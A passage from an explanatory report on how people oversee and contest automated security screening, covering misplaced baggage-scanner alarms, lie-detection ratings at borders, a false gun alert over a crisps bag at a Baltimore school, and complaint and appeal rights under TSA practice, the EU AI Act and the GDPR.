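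Screeners found at least 90 percent of the bombs in every group. But their miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher in the groups where the software had marked the wrong part of a bag containing a weapon. They often recognised that the marked area was harmless, so they weren't simply believing the software.

Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners may stop searching once they have dealt with an alarm. This is plausible, but screeners who stopped early might be expected to answer faster, and response times did not differ significantly between the groups. Eye-tracking could show where screeners looked. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) reports that the centre has run an eye-tracking experiment with software that flags guns and knives, and that it will share the findings after analysing the data.

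Mistakes like these are hard to find in an audit. A record that the screener cleared a false alarm is accurate about the alarm, even though the bag also had a knife in it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to look at the whole image, as the screener should have done. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends instructing screeners to check the whole image after every alarm. The published study goes further and recommends searching every flagged bag.

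The experiment may understate the problem because about a quarter of its images contained a prohibited item, which gave the screeners good reason to keep looking. Airport screeners see far more harmless bags between threats, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm in airports.

### When the software disagrees about a lie

A baggage screener who doubts an alarm can inspect the item that triggered it, such as a hair dryer, but an officer judging whether a traveller is lying often has only a personal impression to compare with the software's output. People tend to prefer their own impressions.

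Elkins and colleagues asked 178 participants to judge whether someone was being deceptive, then immediately showed each of them system output that deliberately contradicted their judgement. Of the participants, 134 were members of the American Polygraph Association and 44 worked with Frontex. The researchers suspected that experts ignore such advice because it threatens their view of themselves as experts, so they tried a technique for reducing defensiveness in which people affirm their worth in an unrelated area before the task. This made participants more objective about the system but no more accurate.

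The researchers conclude that experts feel threatened by software that contradicts them, which is probably part of why they ignored the system. But the system contradicted everyone, including those who had judged correctly, so ignoring it was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment is better evidence of how experts react to contradiction than of whether they should change their judgement in response.

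Explanations may not change officers' minds, because experts don't always read them. *Technology dominance in complex decision making* (2010) describes a test in which students and law-enforcement professionals judged recorded interviews, and reports that both groups frequently discounted the software's recommendations. In many cases, the professionals did not open the explanation when the software contradicted them. Even faithful heat maps and generated sentences would not help an officer who did not open them.

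Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins (2009), in *Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-aided Credibility Assessment*, tried to make people more willing to take advice by involving them in producing it. They showed 167 business students recordings of ten people answering questions about whether they had cheated. Some students had software that analysed the language of the answers, some had software that turned their own impressions of the speaker into a recommendation, some had software that did both, and the rest had no help.

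| What the recommendation was based on | Recommendations that were correct | Users' judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | – | 51.7% |
| Language of the answers | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| User's own impressions | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Both | 62.4% | 55.2% |

Students who had given their impressions accepted the software's recommendations more often, but this did not make them more accurate. The journal version, *Effects of Automated and Participative Decision Support in Computer-Aided Credibility Assessment* (Jensen, Lowry and Jenkins, 2011), reaches the same conclusion.

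Basing a recommendation on the user's own impressions is a worrying way to increase acceptance. When the recommendation was based only on those impressions, it was right less than half the time and repeated a version of the user's own opinion, which an officer could easily mistake for independent confirmation. A traveller who made a bad first impression would then seem to have failed two tests, although both depended on that impression.

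The students who didn't fully follow the language software also had a reasonable excuse. It was right about six of the ten interviews, and coin tosses would do at least that well 38 percent of the time. Following the software every time would have raised the students' accuracy in this experiment from 55 to 60 percent, but the result might have been different with another ten interviews.

### What an officer can find out

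An officer corrects the software's mistakes only if she has information the software lacked, time to consider it, and authority to act on it. A pat-down provides such information.

A follow-up interview usually supplies much less. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for iBorderCtrl, that 13.7 percent of the travellers it flags are lying. An officer then questions one of them and decides from her manner whether she is honest. If he is right 54 percent of the time about liars and truthful people alike, which is about what untrained people manage, and his errors are unrelated to the software's, then

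odds before the interview = 0.137 ÷ 0.863 ≈ 0.159

odds if he thinks she is lying = 0.159 × 0.54 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.186

If the officer decides that the traveller is lying, the chance that she is rises from 13.7 percent to 15.7 percent, and if he decides that she is honest, it falls to about 11.9 percent. He therefore knows hardly more after the second assessment than he did after the first. He would also struggle to keep his errors independent of the software's, because he has seen the red rating and may interpret her nervousness in light of it.

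Interviews help when they produce something the officer can check. If a traveller says she is visiting her sister, the officer can telephone the sister. The call gives him information that was not in the traveller's face or voice, and he could have made the call without lie-detection software.

Officers can also lack the time or authority to act on their own judgement. Many airports give screeners 15 seconds to judge an image, which may be enough for a hair dryer but not for a tangle of cables. An officer at a body scanner may be fairly sure that sequins set it off, but she still has to do the pat-down. Officers in the AVATAR trials could decide what to ask next, but couldn't see the measurements behind the ratings.

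### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Information, time and authority can also be split among different people. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches video from the county's school cameras for objects resembling firearms, raised an alarm over his empty Doritos bag.

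Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
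| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police arrived with guns drawn, ordered several people to the ground, and handcuffed and searched the student. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, they removed the handcuffs once they realised he was unarmed and then looked at the picture from the alert. Several officers concluded that the object in it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

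Within two minutes, people had reviewed the alarm and reached the right answer. Cancelling the alert kept the safety department from calling the police, but it did not stop anyone else from calling them. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* reports that administrators receive both alerts and cancellations for their information, but that a school system spokesperson acknowledged the principal had not known about the cancellation.

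The police had the authority to use force but did not have the picture, or at least the footage doesn't show them examining it until after the search. One of the three reviewers worked with the officers' own department and had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal raised it. The alert reached the officers as a report of a person with a weapon, although it was based on an uncertain object in a video image.

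Afterwards, the superintendent said that the programme had done its job by alerting people to check. The police said that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Both statements may be fair about each organisation's part, but neither explains why the decision to cancel didn't reach the officers before they pointed guns at a teenager. The student told the station that he no longer feels safe waiting outside after practice.

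According to the joint statement, annual safety training will include reminders about what alerts mean. Administrators with concerns are to contact senior school officials directly, and police will remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These measures depend on people remembering them during a frightening few minutes. A safer arrangement would also send the image and the alert's current status with every call to the police. If the precinct had been able to look up the alert at 7:17, it would have found the cancellation and could have asked the principal whether she had seen anything herself.

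### Training, second reviewers and recorded overrides

More training is the usual answer to such failures, but the evidence for it depends on what people learn. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about software that flags prohibited items. Those given detailed information did better on a knowledge test, but they were no better at explaining examples of the software's correct and incorrect suggestions. The group was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a lecture about the software is probably a poor substitute for practising on examples of its mistakes.

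A written procedure may help more. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, evaluated a protocol for resolving alarms on screen and concluded that it could improve detection with three-dimensional images. An auditor can also check whether the screener followed the procedure.

Designers could also show officers how confident the software is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a plain "Danger" or "Safe" message with a version that added two less certain messages, using a simulated subway checkpoint. To measure how well people told dangerous bags from harmless ones, the study used the standard index

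d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so d′ is the distance in standard deviations between the curves for threats and harmless bags. Software that detects 90 percent of threats and flags 10 percent of harmless bags has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. With plain messages, students using software this accurate scored about 11 percent higher than the software alone. With the graded messages, they averaged 1.87, compared with the software's 2.56.

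Extra information about confidence can evidently make people perform worse, but Zhou's experiment is weak evidence for a rule about alarm design. It counted the results of only 18 students, six at each level of software accuracy. Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy fell below the software's, reasoning that he might not have understood or followed the instructions. That may be right, but such an experiment should include people who do worse with good software than the software does alone.

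Adding a second reviewer is more promising if the reviewers work separately. In the 2022 baggage experiment, screeners wrongly cleared 42 percent of correct alarms on the easier images. If two screeners had to clear each alarm independently, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both wrongly clear 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18 percent. More harmless bags would be searched, because the share of false alarms leading to a search would rise from 13 percent to about 24 percent. The real gain would be smaller because an image that confuses one screener tends to confuse others. There would be no gain if the second screener saw the first one's decision and simply agreed.

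Agencies could also record every decision to clear an alarm, with a short code for the reason. None of these experiments tested reason codes, but they would probably work best where a supervisor can check the reason afterwards. For example, if a screener clears the firearm alarm by selecting "recognised object" and typing "hair dryer", a supervisor can check the stored image. A supervisor has little to check when a border officer overrides a red rating by selecting "credible explanation", unless the officer also wrote down what the traveller said and how he verified it.

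The agency would need to record decisions to follow the software as well as decisions to override it. If only overrides require a reason, an officer can search someone after a false alarm without explaining why, but may lose her job for clearing a correct alarm. Officers would soon learn to follow the software whatever they saw. Recording both kinds of decision would also let the agency count how often officers clear alarms and how often searches find nothing.

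Those counts still don't show how many of the cleared alarms were correct. For baggage, an agency could find out by inserting fictional threats into the images, marked as the software would mark them, and counting how many the screeners clear. It can't do the same with lies told by real travellers, and staged lies would have the same weakness here as they do in tests of the software.

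## How a screened person can challenge an alarm

Records of officers' decisions help an agency check its own work, but a screened person has to rely on the procedures the agency offers. Which one she needs depends on what she objects to. The passenger whose thigh set off the body scanner may just want someone to confirm that she was carrying nothing. A traveller whose answer about her sister got a red rating may care more about the note in a border agency's files. A Sikh passenger who sets off the scanner on every trip gains little from clearing the latest alarm, because he objects to the airport using that scanner on him at all.

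An officer can usually settle a dispute over a single alarm in minutes. Correcting a record is slower, and changing how an agency uses a system can take years.

### At the checkpoint

In the US, TSA lets passengers decline the scanner and have a physical search instead, except for a small number whose boarding passes mark them for enhanced screening. A passenger who declines can't get a false alarm from the scanner, but she does get the pat-down that an alarm would have led to. According to TSA's 2023 figures, about 27 percent of passengers using the updated scanners received a pat-down, so declining raises a typical passenger's chance of one from about one in four to a certainty. It barely changes the Sikh passenger's chance, since he would almost certainly have had a pat-down anyway.

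According to TSA's *Disabilities and Medical Conditions*, passengers have to stand unaided with their arms above their heads for five to seven seconds to use the scanner. Advocates for disabled travellers told GAO that wheelchair users who can't do this have to accept a pat-down, and sometimes wait a long time for an officer of the same gender.

The EU also lets passengers opt out of scanning. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in its early-2016 version, required airports to tell passengers, before scanning them, about the scanner, the conditions of its use and the possibility of opting out. Anyone who opted out received at least a hand search.

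A second scan could correct a bad reading, but it is rarely available. The 2022 exception allowed one when the wrong gender button had been pressed, but the 2023 software removed the buttons, and with them the only input passengers could correct. The European regulation mentions rescreening only for cases in which the screener can't tell whether a passenger is carrying something forbidden. The screener must then refuse the passenger access or rescreen the passenger "to the screener's satisfaction".

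A passenger can sometimes show an officer what probably caused the alarm. TSA's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that officers may ask someone with a metal piercing to remove it in private instead of having a pat-down. If a pat-down doesn't resolve an alarm on a head covering, the passenger can ask to remove it in private. This is about the closest a passenger gets to an explanation of the alarm, but without a second scan nobody can be sure that the piercing or head covering caused it.

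The other options, such as a private room and a witness, concern how officers carry out the search. Under TSA's older guidance, a passenger could also ask for an officer of the gender she identified with. Fox News has since reported a policy that only male officers may pat down male passengers and only female officers may pat down female passengers, whatever the officer's gender identity. A transgender TSA officer has sued over the policy.

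A passenger can also ask for a supervisor, who can correct an officer for searching the wrong leg but knows no more than the officer about why the software marked a particular area. Passengers can at least see which area it marked by turning around to look for a yellow box on the screen, as a TSA spokesperson advised Newsday's readers. Those who plan to complain should write down the location, because they may never see the image again.

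### Following a complaint through TSA

Passengers have 180 days to complain to TSA, which they can do online, by phone, by post, on a comment card or through social media. TSA generally uses checkpoint video as one of its main sources of evidence, but its officials told GAO that airports may delete the video after as little as 14 days. A passenger who waits three weeks to complain may therefore find that the video is gone.

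The video can support a complaint about how an officer behaved, but it cannot show what the software reacted to, and the scanner keeps no image.

TSA's contact centre forwards discrimination complaints to specialist staff at headquarters, who investigate and may ask the passenger for more information. If they find a complaint has merit, they can recommend training or refer the officer to local managers, and penalties range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal. In a 2019 case, an officer misgendered a passenger and made remarks he found offensive. TSA accepted that the officer had misgendered him but decided that this was not discrimination, and it sent refresher training to staff at the airport.

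Training is a sensible response when an officer makes a mistake, but it does not help a passenger whose braids set off the scanner even though the officer followed every instruction. GAO describes no step at which an upheld complaint leads to a change in the software.

GAO counted 34,542 complaints of discrimination from 2016 through 2021. In 2019, the most common reason was racial profiling or discrimination, with 1,175 complaints, followed by problems with medicines and medical supplies, with 939. In 2021, there were about nine complaints per million passengers, or roughly 14 a day.

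Complaint counts are a poor measure of how many people have problems at screening. In a 2015 survey of 27,715 transgender Americans, 53 percent had been through airport security in the past year, and 43 percent of those reported at least one gender-related problem there. That is about 6,300 people in the survey alone. The following year, TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers. The two figures cover different years, and not everyone with a problem would want to complain, but the gap is so large that most people with a grievance probably never filed a complaint.

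TSA also couldn't say how many of the 34,542 complaints had merit. It kept the relevant data in three systems that shared no case number, and each system stopped tracking a complaint once staff had passed it on. Staff might record a recommendation for training only in a free-text notes field. The systems didn't readily distinguish complaints about an officer's remarks from complaints about screening practices, so TSA couldn't easily count the passengers who blamed its procedures or machines rather than its staff.

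The lack of independent complaint review is an older problem. Lord (2012) reported in *Air Passenger Screening*, testimony for GAO, that TSA's contact centre had received more than 39,000 screening complaints in under three years, including over 17,000 about pat-downs. The airport officials who resolved complaints were generally in the same chain of command as the staff complained about. TSA headquarters now decides discrimination complaints, so the people deciding them are further removed from those staff, but they still work for TSA.

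DHS, TSA's parent department, has a civil rights office that also investigates complaints. CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services* reported that the administration was cutting it along with two ombudsman's offices, which DHS said "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations". A passenger with a complaint about DHS might well want it reviewed by an office willing to oppose the department. A year after the CBS story, the civil rights office had lost 80 percent of its staff, including contractors, and litigation over the cuts was continuing, according to *Denouncing into the Void*, a report by the advocacy group WOLA.

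### What became of GAO's recommendations

GAO made four recommendations to TSA in 2022 and has closed the one on informing passengers. According to GAO, TSA expanded its checkpoint notice in 2023 to explain who can file a discrimination complaint and how, and added a QR code that opens the form.

GAO treated the recommendation to collect more data on additional screening as at least partly addressed. By about October 2023, TSA officials had told GAO that their new data-collection form recorded head coverings and the cause of any additional screening. When GAO later described the form, it mentioned only a field for disability. If the form did record head coverings, TSA may already be able to calculate how often passengers in turbans receive a pat-down, but GAO has not reported that figure.

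As of August 2024, GAO had left two recommendations to TSA open: to assess whether its screening complies with its own rules against discrimination, and to improve its analysis of complaints. TSA had planned to launch a new case system in autumn 2024 that would track each complaint from start to finish.

By August 2026, none of the four appeared on GAO's *Transportation Security Administration*, a web page of open recommendations. Their absence does not show that TSA had carried them all out, because the page also omits the 2019 recommendation on checking deployed machines, which GAO still described as partially addressed in July 2026.

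The *Protecting Passengers from Discrimination Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would require GAO, which is independent of TSA, to assess TSA's compliance every year. GAO would still need TSA to collect the data.

### Redress for mistaken identity

DHS also runs the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) for people who have been refused boarding, delayed at a border or repeatedly sent for extra screening. It works well when a traveller has been mistaken for someone on a government watch list. Before a flight, TSA compares passengers' names, dates of birth and genders with these lists. A traveller who shares a name with someone on a list can send DHS her identity documents. Once DHS confirms that she is someone else, she can add a redress number to her bookings so that the system distinguishes her from the listed person next time.

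In such a case the mistake is a false link between two people, her passport is good evidence against it, and the correction carries over to later trips. But a body scanner's software doesn't use her name, her passport can't show that a seam in her trousers caused the alarm, and a redress number won't change how the scanner interprets the next image. TRIP might help if her boarding pass had marked her for enhanced screening before she arrived, but it can't help much if her clothes set off the scanner.

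Even in the cases it was designed for, TRIP used to tell people very little. Thirteen people who believed they were on the no-fly list sued, and in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) a federal court in Oregon held that the procedure violated due process because it did not tell them whether they were on the list or why. The government then changed its policy. US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding can now find out whether they are on the list, and may get an unclassified summary of the reasons.

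A sensor-based rating in a file is harder to correct than a name. Suppose a border agency's file says that software judged four of a traveller's 16 answers false. Even if all her answers were true, the entry accurately records what the software did. EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the agency could reply that nothing in the file is inaccurate. The EU's data protection directive for law enforcement partly addresses this by requiring authorities to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A sensible agency would treat a deception score as an assessment too, and add what the officer found out, for example that the traveller's sister confirmed her visit.

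In the United States, the Privacy Act lets citizens and permanent residents ask an agency to amend its records about them, but agencies can exempt many law-enforcement files.

### Challenging the scanners themselves

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued TSA over its use of body scanners. In 2011, a federal appeals court in Washington held that TSA should have asked for public comment before making the scanners a main method of screening. But the court rejected the argument that they violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, and it let TSA keep using them in the meantime. The resulting rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), took effect that May, nearly five years after the decision, and confirms that TSA may use the scanners.

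The case got the public a hearing, which had some value. But it was about whether TSA had followed the right procedure, and it did not help passengers whose hair or anatomy sets off the scanner.

Passengers have had some success suing over officers' conduct. Nadine Pellegrino accused TSA officers of mistreating her during a search in Philadelphia in 2006, but an appeals court did not rule that such claims could go ahead until 2019.

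### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these by use, and its entry on migration, asylum and border control includes AI that public authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools", which would cover a system like iBorderCtrl. The entry applies only where other law already permits such tools, so it doesn't itself authorise them. The Act generally bans software that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, but not at borders.

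Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and agencies that use the systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. TSA gives passengers about that long to complain, so the logs would usually still exist when a complaint arrived. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted face, Article 12 requires the logs to include the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked it. But it has no similar list for lie detectors, so a developer could arguably comply by recording that a traveller answered 16 questions and scored 48, without keeping the video needed to check the score.

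Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and to interpret or disregard its output. They should also be aware that people tend to rely too heavily on software. These design requirements are reasonable, but officers with all these powers can still dismiss correct alarms and accept false ones.

The most useful provision for a traveller is Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which lets her ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision is based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If a border officer refused her entry, she could learn that a deception score had counted against her and what else the officer had relied on. She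 probably couldn't demand to know why the network gave one second of her answer +0.6. If the officer only kept her waiting for 20 minutes, she might have no right to an explanation.

An explanation can support an appeal under other laws, though it doesn't change the decision itself. The Schengen Borders Code, which governs entry to most of the EU, requires officers to give precise reasons for refusing entry and gives travellers a right to appeal. An appeal doesn't suspend the refusal, so travellers may have to pursue it from the country they came from.

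Most of the Act's provisions do not apply directly to airport scanners, because these are covered by Regulation 300/2008, the basic EU law on aviation security. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for aviation security equipment that contains AI. Those requirements include Articles 12 and 14, so future scanners may have to keep better logs. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is not among them and covers only systems listed in Annex III. The Act therefore gives no such right to a passenger who sets off a scanner at an EU airport.

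A port's radiation monitor is probably outside the Act if it follows a written rule, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules defined by people. The driver of the tile truck would therefore have fewer rights under the Act than someone flagged by a neural network, although his alarm would be much easier to explain.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date won't by itself impose the Act's duties on airport scanners, because those duties still have to be introduced through the aviation rules.

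### When software makes the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some protection by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's explicit consent allows such a decision, she can give her own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. At a border, a statute would more likely authorise the decision, and that statute has to provide suitable safeguards of its own.

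The word "solely" excludes most screening, since an officer usually makes the final decision. But in the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if border officers nearly always turned away people with red ratings, a traveller could argue that the software had made the decision.

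The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not cover a body scanner's alarm, even though the officer can't overrule the alarm and it leads to a pat-down. The GDPR covers only personal data, and EU rules forbid linking the scanner's image to information about the passenger. A court might also doubt that a two-minute pat-down affects the passenger significantly enough for the rule to apply.

When the police or another authority processes data to fight crime or protect public security, the law-enforcement directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the article doesn't expressly include a right to contest the decision, though the directive's recitals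 mention one.

Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about a customer refused a mobile-phone contract, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula doesn't meet this duty. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

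An explanation of this kind would suit screening. A traveller can understand "If your voice reading had been 10 percent closer to your norm, this answer would have been green", and an agency that kept the reading could calculate the figure.

### The judgment on passenger data

The Court of Justice's fullest discussion of opaque screening software is in Case C-817/19, decided in June 2022, although the case concerned booking records rather than sensors. An EU directive requires airlines to send authorities details of passengers' bookings. Software compares these details with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive.

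The court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison were false matches when an officer checked them. It allowed the system to continue within limits, such as requiring an officer to review each match individually before authorities act against the passenger. Authorities must also set the criteria in advance, which the court held rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights given to them, without human intervention and review.

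It also raised the broader concern that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, who could then lose her right to an effective remedy in court. A network like the baggage detector doesn't change its parameters after training, so the ban on self-modification might not apply to it. The concern about remedies would still apply, because a judge who can't find out why the software flagged a passenger has trouble deciding whether the flag was justified.

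The judgment also requires that, while an authority is handling her case, a passenger be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. She need not see the criteria themselves at this stage. If she goes to court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

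### Federal policy in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act or the GDPR. The closest equivalent is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements unless they grant a waiver.

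A scanner alarm is the principal basis for the pat-down that follows. Whether a pat-down is a significant effect is open to argument, and the agency makes that judgement about its own system. A passenger who disagrees can't sue under the memorandum. Its 2024 predecessor also required agencies to notify people harmed by AI-supported decisions and, where practicable, to let them opt out. The current version drops both requirements, and people are unlikely to appeal against software if they don't know an agency used it.

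Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year. DHS's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, has more than 200 entries, up from 158 in the December 2024 inventory. On the reporting form, agencies state whether people affected by a high-impact system have a way to appeal. An agency could answer yes because it has a complaints office, even if nobody there can examine the software.

### What a workable appeal needs

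In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argue that each person should be able to challenge automated decisions about them. They think testing and regulating systems in advance is necessary but doesn't do justice to someone the system has got wrong. They base their proposal on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must treat people fairly before depriving them of something important.

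Existing rights to contest a decision differ in how precisely the law prescribes the procedure and in whether it also sets out who should win. The GDPR requires organisations to let people contest a decision but leaves nearly all the details to the organisations. US law on credit-card billing is much more specific. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within 90, and it can't collect the disputed sum in the meantime. The law also specifies what the customer must send and what counts as an error.

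A screening agency could learn from the credit-card rules. Any fair appeal needs notice, reasons, evidence, an independent reviewer and a remedy, and these would look quite different for the two passengers followed here:

| | Body-scanner alarm | Red rating at a border |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A slip with the time, software version, marked area and a case number | A statement that software rated her answers |
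| Reasons | What tests have shown about similar clothes, hair or anatomy | Which answers, which measurements and how far from her norm |
| Evidence | Checkpoint video and her description of what she wore | The recording, her explanation and her sister's confirmation |
| Reviewer | Someone outside TSA who can order tests | Someone outside the border agency who can rerun the recording |
| Remedy | An apology, a new procedure or a software fix | A corrected file, a new interview or a reversed refusal |

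The slip would be cheap, and a shared case number on it would let TSA link a complaint to the alarm and the outcome. The slip could also warn the passenger about the video, or TSA could require airports to keep the relevant minutes of footage once someone complains.

The exact reason for an alarm can be hard to give. Nobody can tell a passenger exactly why her thigh set off a scanner, but if volunteers in the same style of trousers trigger it half the time, a reviewer can tell her that her trousers were probably responsible. With deception ratings, an agency could disclose the measurements behind a rating and still have no evidence that they indicate lying. An appeal would then also have to consider the results of tests of whether the ratings detect lying, because a measurement that doesn't indicate lying is no reason to turn someone away, even if the agency reports it exactly.

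The more a person stands to lose, the more procedure is worthwhile. American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. If TSA patted down 27 percent of two million daily passengers, it would carry out 540,000 pat-downs a day, too many to hold a hearing for each. If 1 in 10,000 of those patted down asked for a review, a small office could handle the 54 cases a day. A traveller facing detention or removal has a much stronger claim to an oral hearing, ideally before the officer acts.

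The remedy also has to do more than resolve one passenger's complaint. An agency can't undo a pat-down, and clearing a Sikh passenger today won't prevent another alarm tomorrow. The reviewer should therefore be able to group complaints and order a test when enough of them describe the same cause. If ten passengers at different airports all mention braids, their complaints together are evidence of a pattern that no single complaint could establish.

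### Secret settings and cleared reviewers

Agencies have a serious argument against explaining alarms. One explanation may reveal little, but if agencies explained every alarm, people could appeal repeatedly, compare the answers and gradually work out what the system misses. An agency also can't easily tell an honest complainant from someone testing the system.

The usual reply is that someone with a security clearance can examine the evidence on the traveller's behalf. A reviewer acting for the driver carrying tiles could confirm that the monitor had followed its settings and judge whether the threshold was sensible for that port. She could then tell him what he wants to know without disclosing any numbers.

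The law already lets supervising authorities check some material that a screened person may not see. When an immigration or law-enforcement authority has developed its own high-risk system, the AI Act lets it keep the technical documents on its premises, but suitably cleared staff of the supervising authority must be able to inspect them. Under the law-enforcement directive, a person whose access to her file is restricted can ask the data protection authority to check it for her. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that she must be able to challenge the result in court, even if the authority tells her only that it has done the checks.

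Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person in closed hearings. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. This can seriously weaken the defence, because an advocate who reads that the person was seen in a certain city on a certain day may not be able to ask her where she was. In the case of a man refused entry to the UK, the Court of Justice held in 2013 that the authorities must at least tell the person the essence of the grounds against him.

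The US court in *Latif* likewise suggested that the government disclose its classified reasons to lawyers with security clearance, or give the travellers an unclassified summary. The government generally chose summaries, and an appeals court accepted its revised procedure in 2019. A court can therefore accept secret review even when it leaves the traveller with little to respond to.

A reviewer who can see the secret file should find screening disputes easier to handle than watch-list cases. The secret is usually a machine setting rather than an accusation, so the traveller can give her side without knowing it. Before opening the file, the reviewer can ask what she was wearing, what was in the truck or whether she had a cold. The traveller still has to trust the reviewer's conclusion. It would help if the reviewer published the number of cases decided in travellers' favour and the number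 left undecided because the agency had kept too little evidence.

A reviewer with security clearance can examine only the evidence that exists. In a body-scanner case, she could read the manufacturer's code and still have no image to run through it.
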